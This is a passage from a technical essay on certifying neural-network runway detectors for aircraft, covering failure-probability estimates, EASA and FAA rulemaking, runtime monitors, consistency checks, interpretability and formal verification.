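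The gap covers only part of the system. Developers can still use DO-178C for the software that runs the network and DO-254, its hardware counterpart, for the computer. They can also trace requirements down to the network as a whole. A measured failure probability then helps show that the weights together meet a numerical requirement.

The result doesn't replace the search for unwanted behaviour that tracing in the other direction makes possible. A detector could stay within its limit for misdetections and still report a runway every time a certain kind of motorway was in view, because BSV's misdetection rule would not count those reports as failures.

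### Evidence on data, training and the deployed model

The failure estimate is one part of the certification evidence. In a 2020 joint report, EASA and Daedalean proposed a W-shaped development process, which EASA describes as an adaptation of the V-shaped cycle used for conventional systems. The developer trains and verifies the model in the first half of the W, then implements it on the aircraft's computer and verifies it again in the second half. Durand and colleagues similarly divide their evidence among the data, the trained model and the deployed model.

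Each image is recorded with its label, time, location, aircraft attitude and a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. This lets the certification team check that no test image was used in training. The team also has to show that the test set covers the operational design domain, with rare cases weighted by how often they occur. It should use the same operational model here as in BSV. If 10% of landings are at night in one and 30% in the other, the two results describe different operations.

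For training, Durand and colleagues recommend recording everything needed to repeat the run, including initial weights, random seeds and software versions. But they argue that certification requires formal traceability only for the certification data and whatever is needed to rebuild the finished model, such as its architecture and weights, because the same training data could produce many different models and the assessment should be of the specific model that will fly.

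This means relying heavily on the final tests. Suppose someone tampered with the training images so that the detector misses any runway with a particular symbol painted beside it. Checking the training data could reveal this failure, but a BSV search over angle and distance would never find it, because no simulated runway would have the symbol.

The deployed model can also differ slightly from the trained one, because converting it for the aircraft's computer may reduce the precision of its weights. This could lower a confidence score from 0.702 to 0.698, which is below Xwing's cut-off of 0.7, and turn a detection into a miss. Durand and colleagues therefore calculate the final failure probability with the converted model. They also check its speed and look for execution errors, which BSV doesn't measure.

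### Whether regulators need to look inside the network

Durand and colleagues argue that certification should treat the network as a black box. Architectures are too numerous and change too quickly for regulators to develop a method for each one, and allowing only interpretable networks would rule out some of the best performers. They compare their approach to hardware qualification, where the applicant shows that a part performs well enough under the required conditions. They accept that looking inside a network can help with development and failure investigation, but consider it unnecessary for certification.

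The comparison with hardware is useful but incomplete. When identical relays fail at random, testing many of them gives a failure rate for the design. Copies of a deterministic network have the same weights, so if one misses the runway in a certain image, they all do, and testing more copies gives no new information. The probability of failure depends on how often the conditions that cause a miss occur, and therefore on the operational model as much as on the network.

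Durand and colleagues, citing EASA's 2023 concept paper, write that the agency considers a failure estimate necessary but not sufficient and asks for further evidence of the model's performance. I think EASA is right, mainly because running more simulations can't test BSV's assumptions that the operational model is realistic and that the simulated images resemble real ones.

EASA also expects developers to explain their systems, though this doesn't always require examining the network's internal workings. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, defines explainability in terms of what users and authorities need to know about a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. BSV's map of failures could supply some of this information, for example by showing pilots the distance beyond which the detector is unreliable. It couldn't explain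 why the detector misses the runway beyond that distance, which an investigator would want to know after an incident.

### The rules as of October 2026

EASA's rules for AI are still proposals. EASA published the first, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 under rulemaking task RMT.0742. It describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. The trade site Unmanned Airspace had reported that it would follow in 2026, but in September Ryan still described it as a future step.

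The first proposal covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them. A runway detector that gives a pilot an extra position estimate could fall into this group. Xwing's autonomous cargo aircraft would probably belong to EASA's Level 3, where a system operates with little or no real-time human intervention.

EASA first explored Level 3 in Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, published on 3 June 2026. The new issue also covers more AI techniques, including reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). Consultation closed on 12 August. A concept paper is guidance that feeds into later rules, so publishing one doesn't mean EASA has approved any particular system.

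In its conference paper, EASA summarises the evidence its framework calls for. The developer has to show that the system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, including through robustness tests, and link this evidence to the aircraft's safety assessment. The developer also has to control how data are collected, selected and labelled, and show that they are representative. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants:

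- Where are the boundaries of the operational domain, and what should the system not be used for?
- Do the tests cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions?
- How does the evidence connect to the safety assessment?
- How will the operator detect falling performance or changes in the data after deployment?

BSV can help with all but the last of these. It finds conditions where the detector fails, which can help define the domain's boundaries, and it produces a number to compare with the limit from the hazard analysis. But a search over two conditions covers only a small part of the abnormal cases. The last question requires monitoring in service, which could also show whether the operational model still matches the approaches being flown.

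The first version of the FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance, published in August 2024, recommends using existing standards where appropriate. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, an article in the trade publication Military Aerospace, describes both the FAA and EASA as still developing guidance for AI.

SAE and its European partner EUROCAE are also writing an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, to fill the gap in DO-178C. In August 2025, the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A companion document on use cases has a target of June 2027, so developers may have to apply the standard for several months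 without it.

The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning that is complete before deployment, and only components up to level C. SAE International and EUROCAE say that developers must still do a hazard analysis, and can't use the standard if that analysis gives a level above C. The runway detector's notional level is C, the highest allowed. In the same notional analysis, a wrong aircraft location is a level B failure. If the aircraft couldn't reliably catch wrong runway corners, the detector itself might need level B and fall outside the standard. Whether the developer can use the standard could therefore depend on evidence that the health monitor works.

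The presentation also describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but it treats safety in machine learning as meeting performance thresholds with acceptable errors. On this view, a BSV estimate would work best as evidence that the model meets a performance requirement. That use is easier to defend than treating the detector like a part that wears out and fails at a constant rate.

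### An FAA-sponsored safety argument for a runway system

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to the same gap. It uses Overarching Properties, a framework the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative way to assure software that existing standards don't fit. The report was written at GE for the FAA as research and doesn't represent FAA policy.

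Its hypothetical system keeps an aircraft aligned with the centre of the runway after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a separate unit, which contains a filter and a neural network. The filter removes images unlike those in the training data, and the network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. The flight management system combines the three results and sends commands to the autopilot.

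The developer has to argue that each network component has three properties:

- Intent: its requirements correctly and completely describe what the stakeholders want.
- Correctness: it meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in it that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable effect.

Each argument rests on premises that need their own evidence. For Intent, Paul and colleagues require development data that suit the operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect examples. This is stricter than Xwing's position that tracing the training data is good practice but less important for certification. For Correctness, the developer must verify the training process, the data used for the final tests, and the network before and after installation on the aircraft's computer. The developer must also keep the development data separate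 from the final test data.

Innocuity is the hardest to show, because nobody can point to the parts of a network that no requirement calls for. Paul and colleagues instead ask the developer to identify every way the component could contribute to a hazard and to write a requirement that deals with each one. They give examples at three levels:

| Level | Failure conditions |
|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of steering, or incorrect steering |
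| Camera units combined | No correction data, or dangerously misleading data |
| Neural network | Wrong output because of image noise or distortion, or no output because the filter rejected an unfamiliar image |

Paul and colleagues rate all failures at the upper two levels as catastrophic, so the system needs level A. They also count a wrong answer to an ordinary but previously unseen image as a failure condition, even though such errors are normal for a neural network. To handle image distortion, they require the training images to include all known variations. To catch other errors, they require the flight management system to announce a failure if all three units disagree for ten cycles in a row.

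The rule, which the report offers only as a simple example, has weaknesses. If two units make the same mistake, there is no three-way disagreement and no announcement. That could easily happen if all three use the same network and see the same dark runway. Another weakness is the delay before the warning, which is one second at ten cycles per second but ten seconds at one cycle per second. In ten seconds, an aircraft moving at 100 knots travels more than 500 metres.

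The network used in the study, a small, publicly available model trained on 179,327 simulated images of a single runway, shows why darkness is a concern. Its average combined squared error for position and heading was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the daytime tests but 15.7 at night. These averages mix metres with degrees and don't measure how often an error would be large enough to be dangerous. A search like BSV could estimate that frequency if the developer first defined which errors are dangerous.

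In this framework, a BSV estimate could support Correctness if the requirements included a maximum failure probability. The failures BSV finds could also add to the list of hazards needed for Innocuity. Paul and colleagues leave the choice of tools to the developer and mention earlier work on using adaptive stress testing to produce this kind of evidence. However, they list how to quantify a network's failure probability as an open question, and they acknowledge that it is hard to prove a list of failure conditions is complete.

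Level A would be an extreme test for BSV. Under the BSV study's operational model, only about 1 view in a billion is steeper than 6 degrees. A detector that failed only on those views would be at a limit of 1 in a billion, so the result would depend entirely on how well the model described extremely rare approaches.

### A critique of using one failure rate for all conditions

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, criticises another kind of statistical safety assessment, in which self-driving cars build up a safety record on public roads. He uses "black-box" to mean a model with a single accident rate for every mile, whatever the road or weather. The term doesn't refer to whether anyone looks inside the neural network.

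His alternative estimates a rate $\theta_i$ for each operating condition and the share of miles $\psi_i$ driven in it. The overall rate is

$$\theta=\sum_i \psi_i\,\theta_i .$$

The model treats both the rates and the shares as uncertain and updates them as new miles come in. In one invented example, the assessor initially expects 10% of driving to take place in the most dangerous of five conditions. Five cars then drive 500 miles without an accident, but 127 of those miles are in that condition. The model's expected share for the condition rises to about 23%.

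Before the test, the assessor is 41% confident that the accident rate is below 1 in 500 miles. The single-rate model raises this confidence to 56%, because no accidents occurred in the test. Popov's model instead lowers it to 36%, because the cars now seem to spend more time in dangerous conditions. Under his published parameters, the expected accident rate rises from about 1 in 436 miles to 1 in 408. If the estimated shares of time in each condition had stayed at their original values, the rate would have fallen to about 1 in 512.

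The main criticism doesn't apply to BSV, which allows for different results in different conditions and weights them by how often those conditions occur. BSV is closer to the approach Popov recommends. It also avoids one of his strongest assumptions, that results in one condition give no information about the failure rate in another. In BSV's surrogate, a test at 3 degrees informs the prediction at 3.1 degrees but has little effect on the prediction at 6 degrees.

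The criticism applies to any condition left out of the search. A two-condition estimate made in clear weather gives no separate figure for haze, and using it for all weather would repeat the mistake Popov describes. The criticism also applies to a simple count of successful landings, because thousands of easy approaches could hide poor performance on a few difficult ones.

Popov also notes that average conditions across a large fleet may be stable even when conditions for individual vehicles vary widely, which is a serious problem for certifying an aircraft design. Suppose 1% of aircraft always land at an airport where the detector fails on 1 in 200 approaches, and it never fails anywhere else. If all the aircraft fly equally often, the fleet's failure rate is 1 in 20,000, which meets a limit of 1 in 10,000. For the aircraft that land at the difficult airport, the rate is 50 times the limit.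 The limit test for conventional automatic landing guards against this kind of averaging, and a developer using BSV should report results for each type of airport as well as for the fleet.

Popov's method uses the miles driven to update the expected mix of conditions, which is reasonable when the driving resembles normal use. This step shouldn't be transferred to BSV, which deliberately searches for failures. In BSV's tests on Xwing's detector, 57% failed. Updating the operational model with those tests would make difficult approaches seem far more common than they are, so the data for updating it should come from ordinary flights.

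Popov's examples show that a clean test record can justify less confidence than before if it also reveals that the system will face harder conditions. The examples are artificial, as he says, so they don't show how large these errors are in practice.

### What became of Xwing's certification project

Durand and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their work was supplementing the FAA certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft. Their paper reports no FAA decision on the estimate, and an applicant can submit an analysis as supporting evidence without the agency relying on it. It isn't clear what became of the project afterwards, or whether any regulator has accepted a BSV estimate as evidence of compliance.

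The open question in the report by Paul and colleagues suggests that in July 2026 there was still no settled method for quantifying a network's failure probability. Regulators may still have agreed on a method for a single project, because they work out with each applicant which methods it may use. Such an agreement would be a useful precedent only if it specified the operational model, the evidence that the simulator was realistic, and whether the limit applied per view or per approach.

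## Evidence for conditions the search leaves out

BSV can't find a failure that depends on a condition missing from its operational model, because the simulator holds that condition fixed. A search over angle and distance would normally use fresh runway markings and a clean lens, so it wouldn't reveal that the detector misses a runway when snow covers the threshold markings or oil smears the lens. If the detector mistakes a straight road for a runway, the search wouldn't count the error even in a scene that contains the road, because BSV's rule counts only misdetections.

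Let $c$ be the chance that the lens is dirty on an approach. The full failure probability is

$$P_{\text{fail}}=(1-c)\,P(\text{fail}\mid\text{clean})+c\,P(\text{fail}\mid\text{dirty}).$$

A search with a clean lens estimates only $P(\text{fail}\mid\text{clean})$. If the lens is dirty on 1 in 1,000 approaches and the detector fails on a fifth of those, dirt causes 2 failures per 10,000 approaches, which is twice the notional limit. More simulations with a clean lens would not reveal these failures.

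The tester could add dirt to the operational model, but somebody has to think of each condition first, and every extra variable makes the search harder. Developers therefore also need other kinds of evidence.

### Monitors that check the detector in flight

A runtime monitor checks the system during operation and rejects images or outputs that look unreliable. Xwing's health monitor is one example. Dario and colleagues distinguish three kinds by what they observe, and built a simple version of each:

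| Monitor | What it observes | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Domain monitor | Aircraft position and attitude from other sensors | Views outside the LARD approach cone |
| Image monitor (out-of-distribution) | The image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges | Images with a value that was extremely rare in training |
| Network monitor (out-of-model-scope) | Values inside the network for each runway it reports | Detections whose values differ from those of correct detections in training |

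The domain and image monitors run before the detector, and the network monitor runs after it. The domain monitor could in principle check the weather too, but the LARD images include no weather data.

Dario and colleagues tested the monitors with a small, fast detector on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways it had not seen before. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, reported a false one, or drew a box with an IoU below 0.7. The first three columns below are shares of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

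| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.2% | – | 20.2% |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Network | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the detector's errors, but they rejected about 41% of the images. The errors they caught made up 9.7% of all images, compared with 8.2% if the same number of images had been rejected at random. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the accepted images, so it was only slightly more reliable on them than it was without monitoring.

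This comparison is a little unfair to the domain monitor, which is designed to reject views outside the cone even if the detector can handle them. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images to be used in a safety-critical system.

They then corrupted the images in five ways, at three strengths each. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the domain monitor had no way to notice. These are the image monitor's results at medium strength:

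| Corruption | Detector wrong | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 45.1% | 44.6% | 0.5% | 53.7% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 42.1% | 42.1% | 0% | 57.9% |
| Fog | 26.1% | 19.9% | 6.2% | 58.7% |
| Frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 32.7% | 13.4% |
| Random noise | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0% | 40.0% |

The monitor caught every error under out-of-focus blur and noise by rejecting every image. Rejecting them all is reasonable if such images are rare and the aircraft can fly without the camera for a while.

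Frosted blur, the corruption most like a dirty lens, is much more worrying. It nearly doubled the detector's error rate, but the image monitor rejected 19.4% of the blurred images, about the same as the 19.1% it rejected with no corruption. Adding the network monitor raised the share of errors caught to only 11.2%.

The image monitor would probably also miss a hidden marking or a road that resembles a runway, because each changes a small part of the picture and hardly affects the overall brightness or number of edges. Unlike BSV, monitors can respond to conditions that nobody simulated, but only if those conditions affect something the monitor measures.

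### Checking the corners against each other

Another way to catch errors is to check whether the reported corners could belong to the real runway. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a method from satellite navigation. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and clock error. With a fifth, it can check whether the measurements agree.

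A runway's four corners give eight numbers, a horizontal and a vertical coordinate for each. The aircraft's pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, which leaves two spare numbers for the check.

The network also predicts a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each coordinate, to show how far off it might be. During training, it learns to minimise a score that, for a coordinate with error $e$, is

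$$\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\sigma .$$

For an error of 2 pixels, the score is 2.0 if the network predicts a standard deviation of 1 pixel, 1.2 if it predicts 2, and 1.5 if it predicts 4. The network therefore gets the best (lowest) score when the standard deviation it predicts matches its typical error.

In flight, the check works as follows:

1. The network predicts the corners and their standard deviations.
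2. The program finds the pose that best fits those corners, giving less weight to the uncertain ones.
3. It calculates where the real runway's corners would appear in an image taken from that pose.
4. It compares these positions with the predicted corners. The differences are the residuals $r_i$, which it corrects for having fitted the pose to the same corners.
5. It divides each residual by its standard deviation, then squares and adds the results:

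$$T=\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2 .$$

6. It rejects the corners if $T$ is above a threshold.

If the errors follow the predicted normal distributions, $T$ follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each spare number. The chance that good corners exceed a threshold $t$ is then $e^{-t/2}$. For a false alarm on 1 image in 1,000, the threshold is 13.8. (The algorithm printed in the paper instead rejects corners when the probability density of $T$ is high, which would throw out the most consistent ones. The paper's text describes the rule above.)

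Valentin and colleagues trained the network on 10,093 LARD images and validated it on 1,261. Depending on the backbone network, the mean error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for a more conventional design. The predicted uncertainties were slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20%.

This small correction matters for false alarms. If the real errors are 20% larger than predicted, $T$ is 1.44 times too large on average, and a threshold meant to give a false alarm on 1 image in 1,000 gives a false alarm on about 1 in 120. The validation set is also too small to confirm very low rates. Even if 1,261 independent images produced no false alarms, the $3/n$ rule would only put the rate below about 1 in 420.

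To test the check on a serious error, the researchers shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres. The check clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones, because no pose could fit both the correct near corners and the misplaced far ones. This is a good result, but it covers only one kind of artificial error.

The check is weaker when the corners share an error. If all four shift 5 pixels to the right, they look almost exactly like the corners of a runway seen by an aircraft pointing slightly further left. The residuals stay close to zero, so the wrong pose passes the check. A road with roughly the right proportions could also pass the check for the same reason.

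*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) extends this approach by calculating how large a position error could go undetected. At 1 kilometre from the runway, the bound on error along the approach path is more than 400 metres with four points, but about 32 metres with 20. Large errors could therefore go undetected in a system that locates only the runway corners, and one that also located other markings would be much easier to check. The bounds cover faults in one or two points at a time, so they would not apply to a smear that displaced every point.

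To use these bounds in service, the developer has to show that the predicted uncertainties are accurate and put a limit on how often the network misplaces a point. BSV could help estimate that frequency for the conditions it searches. The consistency check then covers errors from other conditions, as long as those errors distort the runway's shape. It can't help with misdetections, because the tests assumed that an earlier stage had found the runway and cropped the image around it.

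### What the network bases its answer on

A network can do well in testing by relying on something that won't be there in service, such as a particular simulator's colours. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* looks for such reliance inside a network that locates runway corners.

The network divides each image into 256 patches and represents each patch as 384 numbers. The researchers used an algorithm to find 512 recurring features in these numbers, so that a combination of eight features approximates any one patch. They then compared how often each feature appeared in images from four LARD 2.0 sources. They classed the half whose frequency varied least between sources as content and the other half as style. Content features included runway edges, threshold markings and the horizon, while style features included rendering artefacts and ground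 texture.

The researchers measured how much the network relied on each feature by multiplying the feature's influence on the predicted corners by its average strength across all patches. Content features made up about 82% of the total, but a high content share doesn't show that a network is accurate. A version trained from scratch had a statistically indistinguishable share (80%) and a median error of 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the original network.

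The method also can't detect a shortcut that works in all four sources. If every source shows clear skies, the method treats a feature that depends on clear skies as content. The same would apply to a clean lens or fresh paint, so the method can miss shortcuts that depend on some of the same conditions that BSV leaves out.

The researchers also used the features to build a monitor that accepts an image only if enough of the relevant features are present. It needed only 34 of the 512 features. Given one image with a runway and one without, it would rank them correctly about 96% of the time. However, the images without a runway were crops from elsewhere in the same pictures. The test shows that the monitor can usually detect whether a runway is in view, but the test didn't include dirty lenses, hidden markings or roads.

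This kind of evidence is most useful for explaining failures. BSV can show that the detector fails beyond 3 miles, and an analysis of the detector's features might show that it no longer responds to the threshold markings at that distance. The feature analysis doesn't show how often such a failure will happen.

### When a conventional backup can guarantee the answer

Developers can correct every known error in some neural networks before deployment. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) do this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for simplified versions of ACAS X, the collision avoidance system. The designers of ACAS X had calculated the best advice to the pilot for a grid of possible encounters, but the table of results needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, which is too much for current aircraft computers.

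A neural network can store most of the table in far less space. The developer compares the network's advice with the table at every grid point and saves the correct answer wherever they differ. In flight, the system first checks the saved exceptions for the current encounter and uses the network only if it finds no match. Christensen and colleagues call this combination a safety net.

For vertical advice, the networks were right at 97.8% of about 36 million points, and the combined system took up 223 megabytes. For horizontal advice, they were right at 99.65% of about 2 million points, and the combined system took up less than 5 megabytes. Both combined systems agree with the original table at every grid point. Between grid points, they round to the nearest one, and the guarantee doesn't cover the effect of that rounding.

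This works because the possible inputs can all be listed in practice and a reference gives the right answer for each. Neither is true of camera images. Even an 8 × 16 pixel greyscale image has about $10^{308}$ possible versions, and no existing table gives the runway's position in each.

A table over angle and distance would be small enough, but the aircraft would need to know its position to use it, and the camera is there to find that position. A conventional backup for a runway detector therefore has to come from another source, such as ILS or satellite navigation, or from a procedure such as climbing away. If the aircraft has a rough position from another source, it can use BSV's map of failures as a list of exceptions and ignore the camera in regions where the camera often fails.

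### What formal verification can prove about an image

Formal verification can prove that a detector works for every small variation of a particular image, including variations that nobody has tested. Most proofs cover separate changes to each pixel, but some cover changes that affect the whole picture.

In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) try to prove that a runway box stays accurate when noise, brightness or contrast changes. Their method starts with a range of possible values for each pixel and calculates the range that each layer of the network can produce, ending with a range for each edge of the box. It then finds the lowest IoU that any box within those ranges could have.

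Suppose the true box is 20 pixels wide and 32 tall. If each edge of the predicted box can be off by up to 3 pixels, the worst case is a box of 14 by 26, with an IoU of 0.57, so the prediction is proven to meet a threshold of 0.5. If each edge can be off by 4 pixels, the worst case is 0.45 and the proof fails. The detector may still be accurate, because the calculated ranges are often wider than the network's actual outputs. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) gives a similar one-way guarantee for networks that locate points in an image. A successful proof means the network is robust, but a network can also be robust when the proof fails.

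The variations that Cohen and colleagues considered were small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the largest noise was about half a grey level out of 255 and the largest brightness change was about 5 grey levels. They used 40 synthetic images from one airport in clear weather and a much smaller network than Xwing's. Their network outputs a box for every image, so the proofs can't be used to tell whether it would miss the runway.

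Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) used verification in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* and found that their network was considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. They avoided nearly 60% of the calculations by reusing earlier results. For example, a network that is robust to a large change in brightness is also robust to any smaller one.

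Proofs about the aircraft's movement need a mathematical description of how the image changes with position. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, added such a description to a landing controller to verify the two together. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) calculates guaranteed limits on each pixel as the camera moves or turns, up to 89% faster than before. A homography describes how a flat surface looks from different viewpoints, so it suits a runway better than the buildings and hills around it. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) checks a network that finds runway corners in LARD 2.0 images under combined changes in roll and contrast.

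For BSV, these proofs could cover the untested conditions immediately around each tested point. A simulated success at 3 degrees and 2 miles covers one image, while a proof could cover every slightly brighter or darker version of it. The developer still has to describe each variation mathematically, which is easy for brightness but much harder for oil on a lens or a road that looks like a runway.

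### Counting the monitor's own errors

Adding a monitor changes the failure probability of the whole system. The aircraft may receive a wrong position when the monitor misses an error, and it loses a correct position when the monitor raises a false alarm.

Suppose the detector misses the runway on 1 in 20,000 approaches and gives a wrong position on 1 in 100,000. A monitor that catches 99% of the wrong positions lets through 1 in 10 million, which just meets the notional limit for an erroneous position. But if it also raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 approaches, the chance of losing the camera's position is

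$$\underbrace{0.00005}_{\text{misdetections}}+\underbrace{0.00001}_{\text{errors caught}}+\underbrace{0.001}_{\text{false alarms}}\approx 0.00106 .$$

If the limit of 1 in 10,000 for misdetections applies to any loss of the camera's position, this rate is more than ten times too high, and almost all of the excess comes from the monitor's false alarms. To meet the limit, the monitor would have to raise false alarms on no more than about 1 in 25,000 approaches. Loosening its threshold would reduce false alarms but let more wrong positions through.

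The developer also can't assume that the monitor will catch 99% of errors in every condition. In the tests by Dario and colleagues, the image monitor caught 20% of errors in uncorrupted images. Under medium frosted blur, the detector made nearly twice as many errors, and the monitor caught only 16% of them. Multiplying an average error rate by an average miss rate would therefore underestimate the number of undetected errors.

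Running BSV on the detector and monitor together is more reliable. One search would count a failure whenever the system accepts a wrong position, and another whenever it provides no position. Both results would include the monitor's errors, at least for the conditions in the operational model. For a dirty lens or hidden markings, the developer would need to measure the same two rates on real images, for example by photographing runways through a deliberately dirtied lens.
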